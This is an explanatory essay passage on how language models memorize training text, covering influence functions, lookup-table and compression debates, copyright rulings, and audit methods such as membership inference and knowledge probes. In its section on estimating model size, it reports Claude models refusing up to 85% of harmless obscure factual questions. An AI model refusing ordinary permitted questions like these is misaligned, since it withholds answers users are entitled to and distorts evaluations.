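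These findings may be compatible if the weights that hold a text differ from the weights a model needs to start or continue reciting it. If an attention head helps the model recognize a familiar prompt, disabling the head could stop the recitation of many passages whose wording is stored elsewhere. The head that Stoehr and colleagues identified focuses on distinctive words, so it would suit this role. The distinction also fits the disagreement over layers, since Merullo and colleagues suppressed recitation by editing late layers, while the other studies found the strongest effects in early ones. The studies used different models, but a successful intervention shows only that recitation depends on the damaged part, not that the text is stored there.

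Eichin and colleagues' experiment was also small, with 64 memorized passages sampled per model, and they say the effects of their edits on other predictions are still unclear. Their measurements suggest why copies matter so much. For passages that appeared more than five times in the training data, updates from other texts kept weakening what the lower layers had learned, so the model needed to see the passage again. Memorized passages with fewer copies were disrupted much less.

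### Which documents shape an answer

Another way to separate stored facts from general skills is to trace a model's answers back to its training data. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They estimated how much each of 5 million training documents raised or lowered the probability of the models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions.

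Retraining a model without each document would be impossible at this scale, so they used influence functions, which estimate the effect of giving a document slightly more weight in training:

influence = −(gradient of the answer's log-probability)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the document's loss)

The first gradient shows which weight changes would make the answer more probable, and the second shows how training on the document would change the weights. H is the curvature of the training loss, which Ruis and colleagues approximated with a variant of K-FAC. They divided each score by the information in the answer to compare long and short answers.

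For factual questions, the most influential documents differed from one question to the next and often contained the answer. For mathematical questions, a document that influenced one answer tended to have a similar influence on other answers that needed the same procedure with different numbers. The researchers searched the 500 most influential documents for each question (the top 0.01%) for the answer or the steps leading to it.

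| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, a partial search of the sample found documents with the answer to a step, but these ranked below the top 500. The documents that ranked highly often contained a method instead. For questions about the slope of a line, the top 100 documents included code or formulas for calculating slopes in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger one.

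These findings fit the view that arithmetic depends on specialized mechanisms, because one procedure can solve many sums even though few documents involve it. They also fit the damage to factual recall, since each fact depended on its own small set of documents.

The 5 million documents contain only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training data, so the sample may be missing the most influential documents for the mathematical questions. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the documents they found were clearly relevant and influenced similar questions in similar ways. Their estimates also leave out the attention heads and cover only simple mathematics. In the larger model, the top documents held a greater share of the total influence for mathematical questions than for factual ones. This conflicts with their account, since a general skill might be expected to draw on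 more documents, but they say it may be noise.

Training experiments can test the effect of such documents directly. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training models first on sequences generated by simple algorithms improves particular reasoning skills, and that which skills improve depends on the algorithm. These sequences contain no facts about the world, so any benefit must come from the procedures that generate them.

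## Is a language model a lookup table or a compressed copy?

Critics of language models often describe them as lookup tables or as compressed copies of their training data. We can test these descriptions only if they are precise enough to be shown false.

### What a literal table would need

A literal lookup table has a separate entry for each context it covers, where a context is the sequence of tokens before the next one. Each entry lists the probabilities of the possible next tokens. The table gives no prediction for a context without an entry.

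With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible contexts of 50 tokens. Most are gibberish, but if ordinary text takes about 3 bits per token, roughly 2¹⁵⁰, or 10⁴⁵, are plausible passages. A model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters can give probabilities for any of these passages, but it has only about 10¹² bits, so it can't be looking them up in a stored list.

A weaker version of the claim that a language model is a lookup table must be true. A trained model defines fixed probabilities for every context, so in principle someone could write out its behavior as an enormous table. Lemley and Cooper note that a model's weights are not laid out like a table, but that its behavior can be related to a "stochastic lookup table", one whose entries are probabilities. A pocket calculator's behavior could also be written out as a table, because it accepts a finite number of inputs, but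 neither table would show how the machine computes its outputs.

In a version between these two, a model might store what followed each context in its training data and use the closest match when given a new context. Researchers can test this idea by comparing language models with existing tables that work this way.

### A table built from trillions of tokens

An n-gram model predicts the next token by counting:

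P(next token | context) = count(context followed by that token) ÷ count(context)

Traditional n-gram models use a short context of fixed length, such as the last four tokens in a 5-gram model. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, removed the limit. Their program finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the prompt that occurs anywhere in a text collection, and counts what came next each time. It stores the text itself with a sorted index of all positions, instead of a list of every possible count. This takes 7 bytes per token, so the 5 trillion tokens they indexed need about 35 terabytes, 250 times as much as the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes each.

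For their main test, they used 360 billion tokens from the Pile, an open collection of training text, and removed documents that overlapped too much with the test documents. They counted a prediction as correct if the table gave the actual next token a probability above 50%. The unlimited table was correct for 47% of tokens and a 5-gram table for 29%. When the match was at least 15 tokens long, the unlimited table was correct more than 75% of the time.

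But long matches were uncommon. For half of the tokens, the longest match in the 360 billion tokens was six tokens or fewer. New prose differs from everything in the table within a few words, so the table's prediction is usually based on a short fragment.

Those guesses can be badly wrong. For more than half of the tokens, the table contained only one continuation and gave it a probability of 100%. A quarter of these predictions were wrong, so for about one token in eight the table gave the actual next token a probability of zero. One such token makes the code length of a whole text infinite. Liu and colleagues therefore mixed the table's predictions with those of language models instead of calculating a code length for the table alone.

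The mixture shows that the models lacked some of what the table contained. GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion parameters, was trained on the Pile itself, yet adding the table reduced the bits needed to encode new text from about 2.70 to 2.55 per token. If GPT-J had already stored the same table in its weights and used it fully, adding the table should not have improved the result. When the team generated text with such mixtures, the table sometimes introduced irrelevant tokens that disrupted the text that followed.

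Transformers also learn lookup tables poorly, even when a table is the best solution. An n-gram model with arbitrary probabilities has no pattern beyond the entries in its table. Transformers can represent any such model, but *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) found that simple counting learned the ones with arbitrary probabilities better than transformers did.

### How often simple rules match a model

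A lookup table can be more flexible if it ignores some of the context. After "the tired dog", its prediction might be based on what followed those exact words, what followed "the dog", or what followed the same phrase with any word in place of "tired". *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) built 378 such rules, each using up to the last seven tokens, and compared them with a 160-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4.

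In one story the model had not seen, the next word after "Roxy loved to" was "climb", but the model's top prediction was "play". A lookup rule had the same top prediction. The rule looks up what comes next in sentences that begin with any single token followed by "loved to".

The table shows how often the top predictions agreed over about 22,000 tokens from 100 unseen stories.

| Rules available | Agreement with the model |
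|---|---|
| One fixed rule that uses the longest match | 56.7% |
| Best rule among unbroken contexts of different lengths | 65.6% |
| Best rule if rules can also skip tokens | 71.1% |
| Best rule if rules can also accept any token in a position | 78.0% |

A slightly different way of choosing the best rule raised the last figure to 79%. The corresponding figure for a larger model trained on Wikipedia was 68%.

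Only the first row describes a table that works by itself. In the other rows, Nguyen looked at the model's prediction and then picked the rule that came closest to it. Someone with only the rules would not know which one to use. Naming one of 378 rules takes up to 8.6 bits, while the model needs only about 1.6 bits to encode a token of these stories, so the choice of rule can carry more information than the token itself. Nguyen acknowledges this limit and calls the rules descriptions of the model's predictions, not explanations.

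Even the 56.7% is weak evidence that the model works like a table. The model's top prediction was the actual next token 69.6% of the time, and any two good predictors will often agree because both agree with the text. Changes during training are more informative. The model's predictions first moved closer to rules that use up to four tokens and later moved away from them, so small tables described the model better partway through training than at the end. Its predictions kept getting closer to rules that use six or seven tokens.

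Nguyen also doubts that his rules would account for much of what leading models do. Writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics, for example, takes more than matching words in the prompt with words in the training data.

### Results that no training document contained

New text alone isn't evidence that a language model is more than a lookup table. An n-gram table can also join fragments into sentences that nobody has written before, though many of them will make no sense. A correct solution to a hard open problem is better evidence, because very few new sequences of words are correct solutions.

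In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. The theorem means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day. Scott Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof checker Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have worked through it.

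The standard method for computing the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, takes about n log n operations for n numbers. Later that month, OpenAI proved that, in the usual model of linear circuits, about n√(log n) operations are enough and no method can use fewer. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) describes this result, which also has a proof checked in Lean.

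A lookup table of earlier documents would contain neither proof. A defender of the lookup view could reply that the systems recombined stored steps. This is partly true, since mathematicians also build new proofs largely from known techniques, and a model may well have memorized many of those techniques.

But this reply abandons the claim that the model is a lookup table. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, each chosen from 1,000 known moves. There are 10³⁰⁰ possible sequences, and picking out the right one takes about 1,000 bits. A table of the moves contains none of those bits, so it doesn't contain the proof. Lemley and Cooper make a similar point about Microsoft Word. It supplies every letter needed for *Harry Potter*, but it doesn't contain the novel, because a user would have to type in the whole text to produce it.

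Something else has to choose the steps. Part of this selection may happen outside the weights, because a research system can make many attempts and use a checker to reject the failures. But a checker can't make an unguided search through 10³⁰⁰ sequences practical, so the model must have guided the search towards promising ones. Calling this guidance a table of very abstract patterns would stretch "lookup table" to cover everything that people normally mean by learning.

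The same model could prove a theorem and recite a novel, so the proofs don't show how little a model stores. "Lookup" is a fair description of how a model recites a well-memorized passage, since it produces the rest when given the opening, much as a table returns an entry when given its key.

### Two meanings of compression

Ted Chiang's 2023 essay in *The New Yorker* popularized the idea of a compressed copy by calling ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web". Alex Reisner made a stronger claim in *AI's Memorization Crisis* (*The Atlantic*, January 2026). Citing studies in which researchers extracted whole books from models, he argued that models copy their training data instead of learning from it, and that training is compression.

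In everyday use, a compressed file is one that a computer can turn back into the original or something close to it. ZIP files are lossless, which means that they restore every bit. JPEG images and MP3 recordings are lossy, which means that they discard details that people are unlikely to notice. (In one lawsuit against Anthropic, a lawyer explained the plaintiffs' view of training as lossy compression by comparing it to a ZIP file, which is the wrong kind.)

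If a model were a compressed copy of its training data in this sense, someone could use the weights and a short label to recover a recognizable version of any training document. Llama 3.1 70B passes this test for *Harry Potter* but fails it for *Sandman Slim*, for which it produced a different story rather than a blurry version of the original.

The counting argument rules out such a copy of a large language model's whole training set, and the argument is even clearer for images. Lemley and Cooper quote Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, who said in 2022 that the company had compressed 2 billion images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes, which is one or two bytes per image. Two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 pictures, so the file can't hold a recognizable copy of each of the 2 billion.

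Computer scientists use "compression" in a different sense. Any model that predicts text well can be used to shorten it, as the code-length calculations show, but the receiver needs both the model and the shortened text to recover the original. Lemley and Cooper stress that this doesn't make the model an archive of its training data. Chinchilla, for example, compressed photographs that were probably not in its training data, so its ability to compress them doesn't show that its weights contained them.

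The two senses become nearly the same when the separate message is very short. Lemley and Cooper suggest asking how much information someone has to put in to get a particular work out. Someone opening an ordinary file only has to give its name, while someone using Word to produce the work has to type the whole text. Llama 3.1 70B is close to the ordinary file for *Harry Potter*, and its more weakly memorized passages from *The Da Vinci Code* fall somewhere in between.

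The legal scholar Matthew Sag, in *The Fallacy of Compression*, accepts that "compression" is technically accurate but considers it thoroughly misleading. An MP3 encoder discards the same kinds of information from every recording, by rules its designers chose in advance. A language model memorizes unevenly. Repeated texts are more likely to be memorized, but nobody can predict exactly which works a model will retain or how much of each. Sag adds that proving a model memorized one work does not prove that it memorized everything else to a similar degree.

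This answers Reisner's conclusion well, and the survey of books supports it, since the same model had stored very different shares of different books. But it doesn't refute the narrower claim, which Sag doesn't deny, that a model holds compressed copies of some works. Cooper and Grimmelmann had already adapted Chiang's comparison to allow for this unevenness, with some parts of the JPEG blurry and the memorized parts exact or nearly so. Lemley and Cooper reply that Sag has shown only that the everyday comparison is poor. They say the technical sense of compression helps explain why some works are easier to recover than others.

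### Whether the prompt or the weights supply the text

When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, it showed GPT-4 continuing its articles for hundreds of words with only scattered differences. OpenAI responded that the newspaper had misused the product with manipulative prompts. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the lawsuit by arguing that a toothpick infringes copyright too, because you can find any article in it if you measure the right part in the right unit and convert the number into English.

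Cooper and Grimmelmann reject this joke's premise that copying happens only when a user writes a prompt. They argue that a model can't produce memorized text unless training has put it into the parameters, because "there is nowhere else it could be" (quoted in *The rare bug is an existential threat*). Regurgitation is therefore a result of memorization during training.

The toothpick comparison fails because a toothpick's length can hold very little information. At 3 bits per token, a thousand-word article takes about 4,000 bits, or a number with some 1,200 digits. A toothpick is only a few hundred million atoms long, so its length has about nine meaningful digits. Nearly all of the article would have to come from the choice of unit. In the newspaper's examples, the prompts contained the beginning of an article, and the system supplied the information about the rest.

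The argument depends on ruling out sources of the text other than the model's weights. Some chatbots search the web before they answer. Rijo points out in *Explaining regurgitation* (2026) that text copied from a fetched page looks the same as text from the weights. A prompt can also leak the answer, which is why researchers use matched controls.

Another objection compares extraction to brain scans. According to Lemley and Cooper, *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that a scan may contain information about a picture someone saw, but a separate system must reconstruct the picture before it is recognizable. Similarly, the paper argues, an extracted text depends too heavily on prompts and prior knowledge to show that the model itself contains it. Lemley and Cooper answer that extraction needs no separate system because the model under study generates the text. A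 decoding method chooses the tokens, but greedy decoding and beam search contain no information about the book, so the answer holds as long as the prompt doesn't supply the missing words.

### How easily a work comes out

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model is a "copy" of whatever it has memorized under US copyright law. The law requires a copy to be fixed in a material object in a form stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce the work. Lemley and Cooper are more cautious, and expect courts to apply this requirement by asking how easily the work can be extracted from the model.

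They think a court would probably find a copy of *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B, because a short prompt produces the book every time. They think the model contains no copy of *Sandman Slim* in any meaningful legal sense, at least none that current methods can detect. The hard cases are works that appear only after hundreds or thousands of attempts with random sampling.

Suppose a model produces a passage once in 1,000 attempts. If the model already contains that passage, it seems also to contain the other 999 outputs, and more possible texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. This suggests that the model creates the passage when it runs. But Lemley and Cooper also give a reason to treat the passage differently from the other outputs. It may have a probability of one in 1,000 while each of the others has one in 100 million, and then beam search could produce it every time.

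The second point matters more for what the weights hold, because the high probability is itself the stored information. Lemley and Cooper agree that such a passage is memorized in the technical sense. They tentatively think that if a work takes thousands of attempts to extract, the model probably doesn't contain a copy in the legal sense, because it holds the ingredients and not the finished product.

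A test based on ease of extraction has an odd consequence. A better extraction method could turn a model into a copy without changing any of its weights. The test also matters most for companies that publish their weights, since every download of a model that contains a copy would make another one. Lemley and Cooper themselves call the likely outcome unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the cases they discuss, but had no clients when the article appeared.)

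### What two courts said the weights contain

Two European courts reached opposite conclusions about the contents of model weights in November 2025. In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over nine German songs. The Regional Court decided on 11 November that memorizing the lyrics in the model was itself an act of reproduction (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*).

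The court inferred from the model's output that the lyrics were stored in its weights. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, simple prompts asking for a song's text or refrain produced lyrics that the court thought were too long and complex to appear by coincidence. The court relied on computer science research for the premise that training data can remain retrievable from the weights. It rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify specific data in the model. The law firm CMS reports that the court also considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters.

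That premise is sound, and one can show that a text is in the weights without locating it there. The evidence about individual songs was weaker. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* describes just over 70 words from "Über den Wolken", 25 consecutive words from "36 Grad", and as few as 15 words from some other songs, mixed with invented lines. Researchers usually require about 37 words to count a passage as memorized. A model can also guess part of a refrain from the song's title, so running the same prompts with songs released after training would have been a useful control.

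In the London case, Getty Images argued that Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was an infringing copy from the moment it was made, because its training had involved copying Getty's photographs. The High Court rejected this argument on 4 November. It found that the model's weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" and are purely the product of learned patterns and features (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI*).

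Lemley and Cooper quote another part of the judgment, which states that the weights don't directly store the pixel values of billions of training images and that a single image has only a limited effect on them. Both statements are true of a typical image, but they don't rule out a few memorized ones, such as the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz that Stable Diffusion reproduced. Getty's argument was about how the company made the model and didn't depend on showing that it had memorized particular photographs. The ruling is therefore a reasonable answer to the claim that training always produces a copy, but it is poor evidence about whether the model memorized any particular picture.

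The rulings don't contradict each other on the technical facts, since one model can memorize some lyrics while another doesn't store most of its training images. Neither ruling is final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the Munich case as pending at the Higher Regional Court. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* gives November 2026 as the date of the Court of Appeal hearing. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty now argues an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy. If the judges accept that argument, they could rule for Getty without deciding what the weights contain.

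US courts had not yet decided whether a model's weights are a copy when Lemley and Cooper published their article in July 2026. The *New York Times* case could bring them closer to addressing that question. Sumner notes in *The Model Cannot Hold* that the newspaper's complaint alleges that the parameters "encode retrievable copies" of training works.

In September 2026, OpenAI and the publishers both asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. Rijo reports that OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of verbatim regurgitation, or 0.00012% of the total. The publishers' experts sent more than 250 million prompts to versions of the models that ordinary ChatGPT users don't see. They recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works in the case, and on average less than 4.4% of each.

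The figure from the conversations shows how rarely users receive copied text. That rate depends on what users ask for and on OpenAI's filters, as well as on the models' weights. The publishers' tests come closer to measuring what text the models store, but they can also miss stored text that their prompts don't elicit.

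## How to audit what a model holds, and what an audit can show

People audit language models for different reasons. A publisher may want to know whether a developer trained on its articles, or whether users can get those articles out of the finished model. A privacy regulator may want to know whether the model reveals facts about a person, in any wording. A company choosing a model may wonder whether a high exam score reflects ability or leaked questions. Answering these four questions requires different kinds of access.

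| Audit question | Access that gives the best answer | What an outsider can do with outputs alone |
|---|---|---|
| Was this text in the training data? | The training data | Compare the model's continuations with the real one |
| Can the model reproduce this text? | Token probabilities | Sample many times and look for matches |
| Does the model know this fact? | The weights, to read internal states | Ask in several ways |
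| Does a good score reflect recall or skill? | The training data, to search for the test questions | Test the model on altered or new problems |

Whether a text was in the training data, whether the model can reproduce it, and whether the model can correctly give facts found in it are separate questions. *Killer Instinct* was in Llama 3.1 70B's training data, but the model can reproduce almost none of it. A model can also correctly give an author's date of birth without being able to reproduce any page that states it.

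### Auditing one passage

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether OLMo 2 32B has memorized the last 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from an old Wikipedia entry. Before seeing any scores, the auditor fixes the prompt, the decoding method, the scoring rule and the rate of false claims to accept, here 0.1%. The auditor then scores 5,000 controls in the same way and uses the fifth-highest score as the threshold. In the Wikipedia experiment by Cooper and colleagues, this threshold was 0.0000089.

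If the model produces the audited text with a probability of 0.001 per attempt, the score is about 110 times the threshold. At most four controls can score as high, so the p-value is at most 5/5,001 and the auditor can claim memorization. The number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing the text at least once is

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.001) ≈ 2,995

That is well within a limit of 100,000 queries, so the text is both memorized and extractable. A text that barely met the threshold would need about 335,000 queries, so it would count as memorized but not as extractable by sampling.

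An auditor who tries 20 prompts for the passage and keeps the best score has to do the same for every control. Otherwise the passage gets 20 chances to score well by luck and each control gets only one.

The auditor should check the highest-scoring controls for old text, but remove a control only after finding its text in an older source. Removing controls just because they score high would lower the threshold and void the guarantee. Even justified removals leave fewer controls, which can make the threshold slightly stricter. Without the 12 contaminated controls that Cooper and colleagues found, 4,988 remain, and the threshold for a 0.1% target can be no lower than the fourth-highest score. The auditor can avoid this by drawing 12 replacements.

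Sometimes no good controls exist. For example, there can be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls, so Cooper and colleagues suggest comparing his stories with other mysteries or with a wide range of English prose that the model hasn't seen. The auditor then has to report that good controls weren't available.

About one in every 1,000 unseen passages will pass at the 0.1% level by chance, so a publisher who tests 1,000 passages and presents the only one that passes as proof has shown very little. To keep the chance of any false claim below 5%, the auditor can divide 5% by 1,000 and test each passage at 0.005%, which takes at least 19,999 controls. A claim about the whole group needs fewer controls. If 30 of the 1,000 passages pass at the 0.1% level, chance would account for only about one of them on average, so the model has almost certainly memorized some,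 though the auditor can't say which of the 30 passed by chance.

### Guessing membership from the loss

Most training texts fail a test this strict. Membership inference is more ambitious, since it tries to sort every text into seen or unseen. Morris and colleagues used the simplest version, which labels a text as training data if the model's loss on it is below a cutoff. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of texts labeled as training data that really are) and recall (the share of training texts that the test finds):

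F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Random guessing scores 0.5 when half of the texts are training data. Using their models trained on web text, they fitted a law that predicts the score:

F1 = ½ × (1 + 1.34 × σ(−0.034 × (r − 33.14)))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and r is the size of the training data divided by the model's capacity. (The paper prints the inverse of this ratio, but the formula gives the paper's predictions only when the data size is the numerator.) The predicted score is about 1 when r is close to zero. It falls to 0.75 when r is about 48 and to 0.55 when r is about 107, and approaches 0.5 as r increases further.

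To check the law, they trained two larger models with the GPT-2 architecture on datasets chosen to give particular scores.

| Predicted F1 | Observed, 124 million parameters | Observed, 1.56 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.534 | 0.546 |
| 0.75 | 0.657 | 0.711 |
| 0.95 | 0.980 | 0.959 |

The law predicts the overall decline correctly but is off by 9 and 4 points in the middle, where the curve is steepest and small errors in r have the largest effect.

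Membership inference was easier than extraction in all of their experiments on text. In some cases it reached an F1 of 0.97 even though the model completed none of the training texts from a 32-token prefix. Code lengths explain how this can happen. Suppose unseen texts take between 190 and 210 bits to encode, and training shortens the code to about 150 bits. A cutoff at 170 bits separates the two groups perfectly, but in practice the model will never generate a text that still takes 150 bits. An auditor can therefore have good evidence that a developer trained on a text even if the model can't recite it.

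For current models, the law predicts scores at chance level. Morris and colleagues say this holds for models trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, and a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has more than 200. The prediction covers only this one simple test on average texts without duplicates, so it doesn't apply to a novel with thousands of copies on the web. The largest model they checked had 1.56 billion parameters.

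### Guessing membership from outputs alone

A loss-based test needs probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) use only the text a model generates. They give the model the start of a document, sample many continuations and compare each with the real one. Their main measure is the share of tokens in the real continuation that belong to runs of at least L tokens also found in the output. Coverage figures for whole books are different because they are calculated from probabilities. The researchers usually expect the closest match to be the most informative, because a model is unlikely to reproduce an unseen text closely by chance. More samples tended to give better results.

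On a set of Wikipedia passages, this method scored 0.62 to 0.64 for three versions of GPT-3.5, where guessing scores 0.5. An earlier method, which also needs only a model's outputs, tests whether the model prefers the original text to paraphrases. It scored 0.54 to 0.55 on the two versions for which both figures are available. The newer method does better, but a score of 0.64 is still far too low to support an accusation about any one document.

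Even that score may overstate how well the test works. The training passages came from articles written before 2017 and the unseen ones from articles written after 2023, so a test could succeed by detecting how old a topic is. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge this and built a harder set from old and new versions of the same articles. This removes most differences in topic, but a new version may keep sentences from the old one, which the model may have memorized.

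They also found that newer models such as GPT-4o are harder to test, and take this as a sign of better privacy protection. The law from Morris and colleagues suggests that newer models may instead be harder to test because they trained on more data relative to their capacity. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing the models' sizes and training data.

### Facts a model holds but doesn't state

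To find out whether a model knows a fact, most people ask it a question and check the answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, show how much this can miss. They collect many possible answers to a question, give each a score and define the model's knowledge of the fact as

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

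The result depends on where the scores come from. External scores use the model's token probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of outputting "True" when asked whether the answer is right. Internal scores come from a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognize correct answers from the numbers inside the network. If the internal score gives a higher K than every external one, the model has hidden knowledge.

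One question in the study was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" only 1.2%. The candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, making eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The probability of generating each answer ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, and the probability of "True" ranked five correctly. The probe ranked all eight correctly, even though the model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

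Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The internal score was on average 40% higher than the best external one, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 7.2% of the questions, the model gave no correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate.

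A probe can also learn things that the model doesn't use, so its results should be read with some caution. The researchers trained it on separate questions to keep it from learning the test answers. Luck could explain some of the 7.2%, since a random ranking puts the right answer first one time in five if there are only four wrong candidates. But luck can't easily explain why accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7% when the researchers used the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers. Accuracy reached 32.0% when they added the correct answer to the candidates wherever it was missing.

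Larger models have a similar problem. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95–98% of the facts it tested, by its own measure of encoding, but fail to recall 26–34% of those encoded facts when they answer directly. When they reason before answering, they still fail to recall 11–12%. Failures are more common for obscure facts, and they also depend on the direction of the question.

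A privacy auditor can't conclude from even a thousand wrong answers that a fact is missing from the weights. Asking the model to judge a proposed answer helps, since this method gave the best external score in every setting Gekhman and colleagues tried. A probe can find more, but using one requires access to the weights.

### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

Factual recall can also give a rough measure of a model's size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which Bojie Li of Pine AI first published in April 2026, tries to estimate how many parameters a closed model has from its answers to 1,400 obscure questions. Typical questions are about the founding year of a museum or the specialty of a little-known computer scientist. A model can't work out such answers by reasoning, so one that gets many of them right must have room to store them.

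The questions fall into seven levels of difficulty, set by which of six reference models can answer them. Li fitted a line to the results of 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters) + constant

A model with ten times as many parameters has accuracy about 16 percentage points higher. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li measures its accuracy and solves for the number of parameters. He tested this method by leaving out each open model in turn and estimating its size from the others. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. The 90% range runs from the estimate divided by about 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by about 3.2. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of the questions correctly, which gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters and a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

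The slope makes these estimates fragile, because a 5-point change in accuracy is enough to double or halve them. Refusals can easily lower a model's accuracy by more than that. On one of the harder levels, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85%, and overall accuracy fell from 72.6% to 51.1% between the two. The estimate for Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li also attributes to refusals. He treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

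The first version had more serious problems. It penalized wrong answers, so scores could be negative. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found that the code had raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said otherwise. Raising them mostly helped small models, which flattened the line relating score to model size and made high scores correspond to enormous sizes. Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, for example because several researchers shared a name. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion.

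Sturb and LawrenceC don't believe the lower number either, and take the change as evidence that the method is unreliable. Li agreed about the flaws, and said he should have given a range and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revised version drops the penalty, removes 89 faulty questions and gives the ranges quoted above. The estimate for GPT-5.5 has gone from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion to 4.7 trillion, and nobody outside OpenAI can check which is closest.

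In both the original and revised analyses, newer open models did about as well on obscure facts as older ones of the same size. In the revised version, accuracy rose by 0.13 points per month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Over a similar period, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points per month for models of a given size. If the newer models had improved by storing more, we would expect their accuracy on obscure facts to have risen too. But the rise in GPQA scores doesn't by itself show better reasoning, because developers may have trained newer models on the questions or on close copies of them.

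### Separating recall from skill

An auditor can test whether a model is reciting by altering the problems. In the sheep problem that the edited OLMo model got wrong, Seattle has 20 sheep and the total is 260. If Seattle has 35 sheep instead, the total is 455. A model that still answers 260 is probably reciting, while one that answers 455 can carry out the method, whether or not it has seen the original.

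A drop in accuracy on altered problems suggests that recall contributed to the original score, but an auditor needs many problems to measure the drop reliably. Suppose a model solves 90% of the originals and 80% of the altered versions. With 200 of each, the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points and is unlikely to be chance. With 50 of each, the standard error is about 7 points and the result is inconclusive. Changing the numbers in a problem may also make it harder. The auditor can check this by giving both versions to people, or to a model that has never seen the originals, and seeing whether their accuracy drops by the same amount.

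An auditor can also use problems written after training ended. This test can fail in the same way as the Wikipedia controls, since a new exam may reuse an old question. The cleanest test is a problem that nobody had solved before, such as the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture.

An auditor with access to the training data can search it for the source of an answer. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds long word-for-word matches between an OLMo model's output and its training data. If the search finds a test question together with its solution, the model's score on that question is poor evidence of skill. Short matches are weak evidence of memorization, as they are in extraction tests.

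A search for exact matches can't show which documents a model's answer depended on. It misses paraphrases and translations, and it would also miss most documents that teach only a method, like those that influenced the Cohere models' answers about slopes.

### When a model stops reciting

Developers sometimes need to remove material from a finished model, for example because a court orders it or the material is dangerous. Retraining without the material is expensive, so they use unlearning methods, which adjust the weights until the model stops producing it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the usual standard for success: the model should behave like one retrained from scratch without the material.

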